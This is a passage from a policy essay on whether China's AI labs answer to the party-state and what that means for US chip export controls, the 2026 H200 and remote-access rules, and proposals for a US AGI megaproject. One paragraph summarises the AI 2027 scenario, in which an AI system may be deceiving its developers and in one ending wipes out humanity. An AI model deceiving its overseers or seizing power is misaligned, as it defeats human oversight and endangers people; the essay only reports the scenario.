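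The Carnegie theory works less well for 2026, when several new measures followed scares. The sale of Manus made officials more afraid of losing talent and technology, although Bloomberg's sources said the travel controls weren't necessarily a response to it. Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and about how Washington might use it. Officials may also tighten control when they feel behind in a dangerous technology, which the theory doesn't account for. The researchers thought the weak economy might hold Beijing back, but it doesn't seem to have stopped it from restricting travel or foreign investment. The regulator has been easier to deal with on content since 2023.

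None of these accounts describes a lab openly refusing an order. The clearest success in bargaining came before R1, when companies helped soften the 2023 rules. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu had a chance to argue their case at the commerce ministry's meetings, but Reuters' report doesn't describe what they said. Moving abroad was riskier. Manus tried and failed, and Chinese authorities have investigated other start-ups that left. Renting computing power in Southeast Asia has worked better so far.

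The September investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that the labs also do things their government doesn't know about. On 10 September Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese companies of misusing its Claude models. Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and used the answers as training data. According to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*, Anthropic counted more than 23 million such exchanges from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Some of the exchanges allegedly involved a police case-management system and footage from surveillance cameras near military sites in Chengdu.

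Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing unnamed sources, that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The regulator had summoned all seven before focusing on these two, and it sent officials to their offices to interview executives. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* says the regulator fears a leak of military, police and corporate information to the United States.

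Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in discrediting them, so its figures need independent confirmation. But the regulator evidently took the charge seriously. If it is true, two of China's leading labs were sending sensitive police data to an American company, and the regulator began to investigate only after that company published a report on it. The party-state is very unlikely to have ordered this. Beijing may well have known about and tolerated distillation in general, but the investigation is good evidence that it did not closely supervise how these labs did it.

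## From each account to the case for export controls

The US government can limit the chips DeepSeek buys, even though it can't tell the company what to build. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has controlled sales of the most advanced AI chips to every buyer in China and has also restricted the companies on its lists. Supporters of these controls often describe China's labs as instruments of the party-state, while opponents often describe them as private businesses. The argument for the controls depends less on this disagreement than either side tends to assume.

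### The argument in four steps

The usual case for controls goes like this:

1. Advanced chips make a country's AI more capable.
2. More capable AI is useful to armed forces and intelligence agencies.
3. The Chinese state will obtain the AI that Chinese companies build.
4. So the United States should deny advanced chips to the whole of China.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that leading Chinese developers have repeatedly named limited computing power as a core obstacle to competing with American labs at the frontier. The Chinese developers make up part of the shortfall with better methods. DeepSeek, for example, devised a form of "sparse attention" that cuts the computing and memory a model needs, and Chan notes that Zhipu and others have adopted it. But a lab with both good methods and plenty of chips would make more progress.

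AI's military usefulness doesn't depend on who runs the labs either, but it is a weaker reason for controlling chips than it first appears. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s in 2025 wanted them for models that anyone can download. An army that needs a few dozen chips can probably get them from smugglers despite the rules, but a frontier lab is much easier to deprive because it needs tens of thousands. Countrywide controls therefore affect the army mainly by holding back the labs whose models it may use later.

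The link from the labs to the state is the most important part of the argument for export controls. If the state directed the labs, officials could order a model for the PLA. If the state could only compel cooperation, a lab would build what it liked and hand over the model on demand. And if a lab publishes its weights, PLA engineers can download them. Any one of these would be enough to get a model to the PLA. The public record has no documented case of the PLA setting a frontier lab's research agenda, but Chinese law provides for compelled cooperation, and the labs have published many of their best models.

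Open release is a limited basis for export controls, however, because the PLA can also download American open-weight models. Chip controls therefore deny it only the margin by which Chinese models surpass the best open models from elsewhere. That margin exists partly because most of the top American models are closed. Chan wants Washington to consider paying American labs to release stronger open models, which would narrow it. If Chinese labs instead stopped publishing their best work, as Alibaba briefly did in 2026, the case for controls would have to rely on the state's power to compel the labs, which planners can reasonably assume it would use in a crisis.

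Most of the case for controls therefore holds even if the labs are private, though it is somewhat less urgent. A government that directed the labs could move their chips to military work first and combine several companies' chips in one project. If the labs are private, the controls also do more harm to civilians, because they fall mainly on companies that make chatbots, shopping assistants and office software, and on their customers.

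The four steps also leave out two assumptions. One is that American officials can't reliably sell to harmless Chinese buyers while refusing dangerous ones. The other is that China can't easily replace the missing chips, so withholding them hurts China more than it hurts American companies. Much of the policy debate in 2026 was about these assumptions, and neither is about who directs the labs.

### The Select Committee's version

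The House Select Committee on the CCP starts from Beijing's intentions in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), its April report on chips and chipmaking tools. The committee writes that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications," a passage it repeated in its press release, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). The committee adds that Beijing wants to strengthen its military, withstand foreign pressure and keep the most important technologies "under Party-state control".

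The committee cites as evidence Xi Jinping's call for an AI system under Chinese control and national plans going back to 2015. These are good evidence of what China's leaders want, but they don't show that the labs are carrying it out. Alibaba and ByteDance's reported use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia suggests otherwise.

The committee then argues that China depends on Western supply. It cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States and its partners can make 35 to 38 times as many advanced logic chips as China, after adjusting for quality. China's own production of high-bandwidth memory in 2026 would be enough for about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. The committee concludes that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign tools, memory, rented computing power and capabilities copied from American models.

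That conclusion goes too far. One paragraph earlier, the committee writes that the constraints "have not stopped China's progress at the model layer; they have shaped it". Its memory estimate is also hard to reconcile with Chan's testimony, given the day the committee published the report, that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026. Stockpiles may explain part of the difference, since the committee says all known teardowns of Huawei's AI chips have found foreign components that the company had stockpiled.

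The narrower finding, that Chinese labs still need foreign hardware for their best work, is much better supported. This finding matters equally whether a lab answers to a ministry or to its founder, and most of the committee's recommendations follow from it.

| Proposal | What it would do | The committee's reason | Does it need state direction of the labs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Control key chipmaking tools across China and ban servicing them in advanced plants | Officials can't check where tools end up | No |
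| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require licences for advanced AI chips bound for countries of concern | Chinese companies buy chips just below the limits | No |
| SCALE Act | Set export limits according to what China can make itself | Imports fill the gap while China builds its own industry | No, but it assumes a national chip effort |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce control rented computing power as it controls exports | Labs use restricted chips in other countries | No |
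| Chip Security Act | Require technical means of detecting diverted chips | Smuggling has grown | No |
| Entity List review | Consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | The labs copied American models | No; the test is conduct |
| Espionage referrals | Send distillation cases to prosecutors | Copying harms American security | Partly |

The espionage proposal comes closest to requiring proof of state direction. The committee calls distillation "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed" and wants prosecutors to consider using the Economic Espionage Act. That law treats theft of trade secrets as a more serious offence when the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. A lab that copies OpenAI to catch up with its competitors has a commercial motive, so prosecutors would need to show more than that the copying was "state-adjacent" to prove the more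 serious charge.

The committee also writes that, under military-civil fusion, the party-state "systematically" absorbs capabilities gained through fraud into military, intelligence and police programmes. Military tenders show that PLA units want the labs' models and suggest that some use them. "Systematically" implies an organized transfer that the tenders don't show, but the argument for chip controls doesn't require one.

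### From listed companies to a whole country

Washington extended its export controls from named companies to China as a whole before most of today's disputed labs existed. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, dates the first countrywide chip rules to 7 October 2022. DeepSeek and Moonshot started the following year, so a judgement about them can't have been the reason for the rules. The bureau was concerned with China's military modernization and its surveillance of its own people.

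When the Bureau of Industry and Security later expanded the rules in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), it relied on military-civil fusion, reasoning that civilian innovation in China also advances military capability. That is a reason to distrust any distinction between civilian and military buyers, even if every civilian buyer chose its own projects.

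The Select Committee prefers countrywide controls for mostly practical reasons. In 2024 researchers discovered that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had made a key part of a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei had been under a strict American ban since 2020. Another Chinese company, Sophgo, had ordered nearly three million of these parts as if for its own products. The committee also points to Huali Microelectronics, which was reportedly preparing an advanced production line at its plant in Shanghai. Huali was not on the Entity List, and the committee feared the plant would have all the tools it needed before the United States and its allies agreed to restrict it.

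The committee contrasts these cases with the Dutch ban on selling China extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced equipment for printing chips. The ban has covered the whole country since 2019, and China still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale. Controls on the older generation of machines applied to fewer buyers, and China's share of the Dutch manufacturer ASML's sales of those machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

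The party-state does matter to this argument in one way, by restricting inspections. American officials who want to check where a machine has gone need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take months, and Chinese security personnel escort them. A narrower list would be easier to enforce if Beijing allowed proper inspections. Its refusal is a good reason for a broad rule, even if every company to be inspected is private and honest.

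The rules' wording fits this practical explanation better than one based on state direction. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The requirement applies equally to state-owned telecoms companies and founder-controlled start-ups. It also covers companies from the other countries under American arms embargoes, without any finding about who runs them.

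### Private labs as an argument on both sides

If Chinese labs choose their own work, one obvious response is to deny chips only to the PLA and its suppliers. American rules mostly worked that way before October 2022. A narrow rule would spare hospitals, carmakers and civilian developers, preserve American sales, and give Beijing less reason to replace American suppliers.

Narrow controls would also be very hard to enforce. Most of the PLA's AI suppliers in CSET's study came from outside the established defence industry, and an American exporter would struggle to identify them. The PLA's purchases can also be tiny. Narrow controls would therefore target the small shipments that are easiest to hide, while leaving the labs free to buy the large ones that matter most for new models.

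The same account of the industry can also support the opposite conclusion. McFaul and Bresnick, who found that commercial labs rather than the government develop China's best models, still favour tighter limits on chips. Private competition may even make the controls work better. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek are rivals and keep their scarce chips separate, while a state that ran the labs could combine them in one training run. The start-ups also have to pay for scarce hardware out of limited funds.

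But private companies are good at finding ways around a shortage. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using thousands of banned Nvidia Blackwell chips to build its next model, and a senior US official later told Reuters that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia-powered servers to China. Rhodium Group calls smuggling, foreign cloud services and distillation partial solutions that are vulnerable to tighter American policy.

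Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, made one of the best-known arguments for export controls without describing DeepSeek as a state project. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published shortly after R1's release, he wrote that he did not see the company as an adversary and that its researchers seemed to be curious people who wanted to build useful technology. But he added that they were beholden to an authoritarian government. He was relying on the compelled cooperation argument described above.

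Amodei also denied that DeepSeek's low costs made controls pointless. Training had been getting cheaper for years, he argued, and labs spent the savings on more capable models. He expected the most powerful systems to need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, and he thought China could not obtain that many if Washington enforced the controls well. R1 alone was therefore not enough to settle whether controls would work, since they could fail to stop a good reasoning model in 2025 and still prevent a much larger training run two years later.

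Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in May 2025 that the controls had failed. In his view, they had deprived American companies of a large market and given Chinese chipmakers more government support and a stronger motive to improve. He would rather have Chinese developers build on American technology. Chinese suppliers have gained share in China's AI chip market since 2023, which fits his account. But market share doesn't measure how much computing power the labs have, because Chinese suppliers could win most of a market that the controls had made much smaller than it would otherwise be.

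Both men had money at stake. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would gain if DeepSeek ran short of chips, while Nvidia loses sales when Washington refuses a licence. Their factual claims are worth checking separately. Amodei's claim depends on how much computing power the best models need, and Huang's depends on how quickly Chinese replacement chips improve.

Analysts who see China as a hostile, planning state don't always support export controls either. Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) describe China as an adversary bent on dominating advanced industries in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They still oppose cutting off most sales, because that leaves the Chinese market to Chinese companies. They also criticize the Select Committee for judging American business by whether it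 helps China's military or surveillance state, since other suppliers would usually step in if American companies withdrew. Their objection is sound for products with close substitutes but weaker for advanced AI chips, where the committee's own figures suggest that no Chinese supplier could replace Nvidia soon.

At the committee's April hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs another think tank, the Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared selling China the best AI chips to selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). The comparison relies on the state-directed account because it likens the Chinese buyers, which are mostly companies with products to sell, to the Soviet government, which would have bought the rockets for its own space programme.

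### The H200 rule of January 2026

In January 2026 the US government loosened its export controls without saying that it had changed its view of China's labs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

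The exporter has to certify that the sale meets several conditions. The chips must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. The company can't ship more of a given chip to China and Macau than half the number it has shipped for use in the United States. Chinese companies were reportedly ready to buy more than 400,000 H200s, which would require American shipments of at least 800,000. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the transaction must comply with the controls on military users. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

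The Bureau of Industry and Security said relaxing its license review for H200 chip exports to China and Macau was necessary to ensure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, and that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a bureau statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes President Trump giving American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers as his reasons.

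These reasons concern how much denying exports hurts the United States and how large its lead is, not who directs the labs. Yet the conditions rely on private companies more than the officials acknowledged. A Chinese buyer that promises to keep the PLA off its servers would have to keep that promise even if its own government asked it not to. Anyone who believes Beijing can compel any company to cooperate should put little trust in the certificate.

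Under the rule, officials can also consider a Chinese company's application on its merits if the H200s go to China, but they will still presume refusal if the chips go to its subsidiary in, say, Singapore. The opposite would make more sense if fear of the Chinese state were the main consideration, because Beijing's power is greatest at home. One practical explanation is that the new policy covers only chips exported from the United States, where a laboratory can test them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Washington also raised tariffs on chips with the same performance at about the same time.

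The Select Committee objected that H200s would help China until it could make enough good chips itself. The figures support this concern, since the purchases under discussion exceeded the 275,000 Ascend processors that China could make enough memory for in 2026, and the H200 is the better chip. The committee added that each H200 sold to China used memory and packaging capacity that American data centres needed.

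### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The January rule dealt with chips that enter China, but Chinese labs had also been renting chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to an ambiguity in the bureau's export ban. Since October 2023 the ban had covered advanced chips exported to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly say whether that included computing power sold as a service. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

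The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", as an executive order now requires.) Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or through others, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Officials will review applications case by case. Data centres already selling such access have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

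National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule would reach it. ByteDance's reported deployment of 36,000 newer chips in Malaysia is far above it.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau says carry an unacceptable risk of diversion. Chips for American companies or their subsidiaries are exempt if whoever exports or transfers them files the required reports. The bureau also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that it had never enforced.

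The bureau's stated reason is close to the four-step argument. It says large amounts of computing power can train or run models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, since a company barred from buying a chip should not be able to rent it. In its summary of the rule, the bureau does not claim that Beijing directed Alibaba or ByteDance to go abroad.

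Officials made one exception to the licence requirement based on use, for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, because these "do not pose the same national security threat". The exception could matter a good deal to ByteDance, which needs computing power for both its video feeds and its AI models. Data centre operators will have to establish which of the two their customer is running, and the case for countrywide controls rests on the assumption that such checks are unreliable.

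The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of a split between agencies. It also notes that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers to control such sales. A court may have to decide whether the bureau already had those powers.

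### How the controls changed Beijing's role

Chan argues that American controls made the Chinese state more active in chipmaking. He identifies two shocks. Under the first Trump administration, Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories and China lost the chance to buy the most advanced lithography machines. The second shock was the chip and equipment controls of 2022 and 2023, which he says persuaded Chinese policymakers to seek independence across nearly the whole supply chain, from machines to finished processors.

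Beijing had announced much of this ambition by 2014, so the controls accelerated an existing effort. The Select Committee accepts that Beijing intends to make its own advanced chips and asks why American exports should help it in the meantime. The committee and Chan disagree mainly about time horizons. Chan thinks controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

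The evidence so far supports the first half of Chan's claim better than the second. Beijing is clearly trying harder, but it isn't yet clear that China will end up with more or better chips than it would have had with free access to Nvidia's. Chinese foundries have to make advanced chips by passing them repeatedly through older machines, which raises costs and spoils much of the output. They hope to increase production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years. A Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype of the newer machine that China can't buy, though commercial use is probably still years away.

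Chan also wants controls, but selective ones. He would keep technology from companies linked to the PLA, continue to restrict the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and put most of Washington's effort into American energy supply, research and open models. His position depends more on how China responds to pressure than on whether its labs are private.

The controls also affect the labs themselves. A lab that could buy any chip it wanted would have little reason to work with Huawei, but under the controls, labs have worked with Huawei and Cambricon to make their models run well on Chinese hardware, partly under official pressure and partly because they needed an alternative. Loosening the controls also gave Beijing a new decision, since Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance needed its approval as well as Washington's to buy H200s.

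The November rule may increase that dependence by making it harder to rent chips abroad. A lab that can't get a licence for foreign computing power can use domestic chips, seek both governments' approval for H200s, or turn to smugglers. Mahmood told the Select Committee that China's weakness in semiconductors is one reason it increasingly competes by illegitimate means, and he expected such methods to eventually involve the security agencies. If he is right, tighter controls could push private labs towards the agencies he is worried about.

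Supporters of controls can accept that risk, because a lab that depends on the state but has few chips may be less dangerous than an independent lab with many. But analysts should then be careful about treating closer ties between the labs and Beijing after 2022 as proof that the labs were state instruments all along, since American policy gave both sides reasons to move closer.

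## From each account to the case for a US race or megaproject

Washington limits chip exports to slow China down. Some Americans also want a megaproject, a government-led national programme to speed up the development of advanced AI in the United States. This proposal needs stronger evidence about China than export controls do, since the controls make sense if the party-state can obtain whatever Chinese labs build. A megaproject is justified only if China might reach some decisive capability before American companies do on their current course, so the case for it depends much more on Beijing's aims.

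### The commission's Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal is the first of the ten key recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved that November. They asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

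The commission recommended that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Reuters' Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. Kuiken, one of the commissioners, later told Axios (2025) that the commission had left such details to the executive branch. He pictured contracts with industry like those behind the atomic bomb and the moon landing. The plan is therefore closer to a very large procurement programme than to nationalizing OpenAI.

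The commissioners set out their evidence about China in a chapter of the full report, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). They recount how Google's AlphaGo beat China's best Go player in May 2017, how the State Council issued its AI plan two months later, and how ChatGPT surprised the Chinese industry in 2022. They also cite the AI Plus initiative. This is good evidence that the government wants a strong AI industry and wide use of its products, but a country can want both without trying to build AGI.

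The chapter also gives reasons to doubt that China was about to win. The commissioners found the United States ahead in chips, computing power and models, and thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale on the best AI chips with current technology. Their closest description of a state effort was that China was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to build advanced models. The word "ostensibly" encourages readers to count private labs as state projects, but the finding gives no example of such a lab.

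Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, went further than the report, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked that claim the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in his newsletter, Obsolete. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the passages that recommend the American programme. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

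That is Lovely's best point, but his evidence about Beijing is weaker. He notes that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, only slightly more than existing market forecasts for China, which makes it look like an ordinary industrial target. But officials set that target before ChatGPT existed, so it is a poor guide to what Beijing wanted in 2024. Lovely is careful not to rule out that China is racing.

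He also lists technical mistakes in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the draft, but they don't show that the report is wrong about Beijing. His complaint about the definition of AGI is more serious. Building a system that equals people is a very different goal from building one that surpasses the smartest people at everything, and the managers of a crash programme would need to know which they were pursuing.

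The commissioners receive classified briefings and can add a classified annex to their reports, so they may have had better evidence that they couldn't publish. But Kuiken didn't cite such evidence when he defended the proposal. He told Axios in February 2025, two weeks after R1 came out, that he had urged his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them one day that China was further ahead than they had thought. His emphasis on surprise suggests that the agencies had not already found a Chinese AGI programme.

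Kuiken was in effect arguing for insurance. He had a point, because R1 had just surprised almost everyone. But it had apparently surprised China's leaders too, which makes it weak evidence that Beijing is running a race. Insurance also costs money, and because his argument holds whatever the evidence shows, Congress can't use it to decide how much to spend or when to stop.

In its next report, in 2025, the commission instead made a new federal body for economic statecraft its top recommendation, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It also called for a national initiative on quantum technology, and in doing so grouped AI with quantum as fields whose leader "will control the encryption of the digital economy", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

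It is unclear whether the commissioners dropped the AGI programme or moved it into their second recommendation of 2025, on advanced technology competition with China, because that recommendation is classified. When the host of ChinaTalk asked about it, Kuiken referred him to the annex, then recalled the AGI proposal and said the commission had been "way ahead of the curve". The host joked that a few trillion dollars of global capitalism had done the job without government action. This is a fair objection to the 2024 plan, because if the aim was to make American companies spend enormous sums on advanced AI, they were soon doing so anyway.

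In March 2026 Ngor Luong, a policy analyst on the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, wrote in *Two Loops* that China's approach implies a "fundamentally different theory" of AI leadership, in which a country wins through widespread adoption and constant improvement rather than a single breakthrough model. A staff paper doesn't bind the commissioners. But if Luong is right, their programme would have prepared the United States for a race that China was not running.

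### Mobilization as forecast, fact and assumption

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much fuller case for a government project five months before the commission. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that superintelligence would soon follow and that whoever had it would gain a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no start-up could handle such a technology safely.

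In his essay, Aschenbrenner forecast that China would mobilize, but didn't claim that Beijing was already racing. He expected an extraordinary effort once China's leaders understood the stakes, and thought they could compete by stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American labs and building power stations and data centres faster than the United States. He noted that in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. This is evidence of what a mobilized China could build, but not that its leaders will decide to mobilize, and chips have since limited Chinese labs more than electricity has.

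*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, puts dates on a similar forecast. In mid-2026 the Chinese leader gives up his caution and nationalizes AI research. Researchers from different companies join a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional lab, and most new chips go to a guarded site beside a nuclear power station. Chinese spies steal an American model early in 2027. Later that year the leading American lab and the US government must decide whether to slow work on a system that may be deceiving them, and the strongest reason to continue is that China is only months behind. In one of the two endings they continue, and the AI later wipes out humanity.

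The scenario's date for nationalization has passed. Beijing has restricted the travel of leading researchers and blocked foreign buyers, as a government preparing to mobilize might. But China is still far less centralized than the scenario depicts. Liang Wenfeng still controls DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly used rented chips in Southeast Asia, and there is no public sign that rival labs have pooled their hardware. The scenario does not present its dates as exact, so mobilization could still come later.

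OpenAI presented state control as a fact in its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, which called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". DeepSeek had no known state shareholder at the time, and OpenAI cited no order from an official. It then warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. That is a claim about compelled cooperation, which falls well short of state control.

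In the same submission, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. It had commercial reasons to want both. It warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data that American companies could not use. That argument works equally well if DeepSeek is an ordinary private business, since a lab owned by a hedge fund can train on copyrighted books as easily as a state-run lab can.

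Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took the rivalry equally seriously but opposed a Manhattan Project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that Beijing would respond if the United States started building what Beijing saw as a superweapon. It could hack or sabotage the project, or even attack its data centres, which are too large to hide. They thought this threat could keep the peace, because each power would hold back from a bid for dominance if it expected its rivals to cripple the attempt. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

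Their argument assumes that the Chinese state is capable, follows American progress closely, and would risk a crisis to stop it. It does not depend on China racing or on Chinese labs taking orders from the state. If Chinese officials care mainly about putting AI into factories and hospitals, they may notice the danger too late to deter anyone. The reported alarm in Beijing over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 suggests that they are at least watching.

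### Does Beijing want AGI?

Chan, who told the Select Committee that China's policymakers are not pursuing AGI, said officials and industry are running several other races, to build efficient models, get AI widely adopted and put it in physical machines. For example, local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. Chan argued that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition came down to computing power and a race to AGI.

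American companies spend much more, which supports his view. According to Luong's figures in *Two Loops*, xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably have tried harder to close that gap, at least by putting the chips it had in one place.

But low spending could reflect a shortage of chips and capital as well as a lack of interest. Chan himself cites both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities as causes. Luong calls it an "open question" whether China prefers its approach or has adapted to necessity. The answer matters for forecasts. If Beijing settled for AI adoption because it lacked chips, it might change course once Chinese factories can make enough of them.

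The labs' own ambitions are clearer. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and he repeated this to investors in 2026. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. In September 2025, he described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. These statements help companies attract staff and capital, as similar ones do in California. They are also consistent with DeepSeek's behavior, since it put research ahead of revenue for years.

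The private-initiative account could therefore also support the case for a race. If a private Chinese lab built AGI for its own reasons and the party-state then demanded the model, Washington would face much the same danger as if a ministry had ordered the lab to build it. But this account supports a megaproject less than it supports ordinary competition, because American companies already outspend private Chinese labs by a wide margin. The argument for a megaproject depends on Beijing adding money, chips and coordination that the labs can't provide for themselves.

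Official texts are hard to interpret partly because *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "general AI" or "AGI", and English translators use both. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission paper takes it to mean broadly capable AI for goals such as higher factory output, without any claim that the system equals human intelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called in a single sentence for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to the risks. It may have meant little more than systems like ChatGPT.

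For this reading of the term, Luong cites a 2022 paper by William Hannas and colleagues at CSET. But Hannas is also one of the analysts who take China's AGI ambitions most seriously. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), which he wrote with two colleagues, describes a state-backed effort to spread AI through the city's industry and administration. It argues that systems that learn from the real world in this way offer a path to AGI, as an alternative to the large language models in which American companies have invested heavily.

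If Hannas and his colleagues are right, the contrast between adoption and AGI is too simple, because Beijing could be pursuing AGI through adoption. Their evidence is stronger on official ambition than on results, since no Wuhan system has come close to the abilities of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models. Their argument would also give little support to the commission's proposal. Priority contracts for data centres would help the United States win a contest in training large models, but would be a poor response to a rival pursuing AGI by deploying AI in its factories and streets.

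At least one prominent scientist inside the Chinese system has called for a national AGI project. In March 2023, Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed that China treat AGI as the modern equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme for nuclear weapons and space. He made the proposal as a member of the country's top political advisory body. But neither the 2025 AI Plus text nor the current five-year plan sets up such a programme.

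The public record supports Chan's view of the central government better than the opposing view, though parts of the party-state and several private labs want something more ambitious. A secret programme is possible, but a large one would need tens of thousands of advanced chips and many of the labs' researchers, and their disappearance would be hard to hide.

### Can the race story create the race?

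In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that belief in a US-China race to superintelligence is more dangerous than the facts behind it. He finds little evidence that China is running such a race, and warns that Americans who act as if it were may start one. He and Stephen Cave made a related argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They feared that talk of a race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety, even if nobody was racing, and make cooperation harder.

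If American officials announce that they must get AGI before China does and use it to keep a lasting advantage, Chinese officials, who may have thought of AI mainly as an industrial technology, could conclude that they must prevent this. They would then put money and chips into a national project, and Americans who had warned of such a project would feel vindicated.

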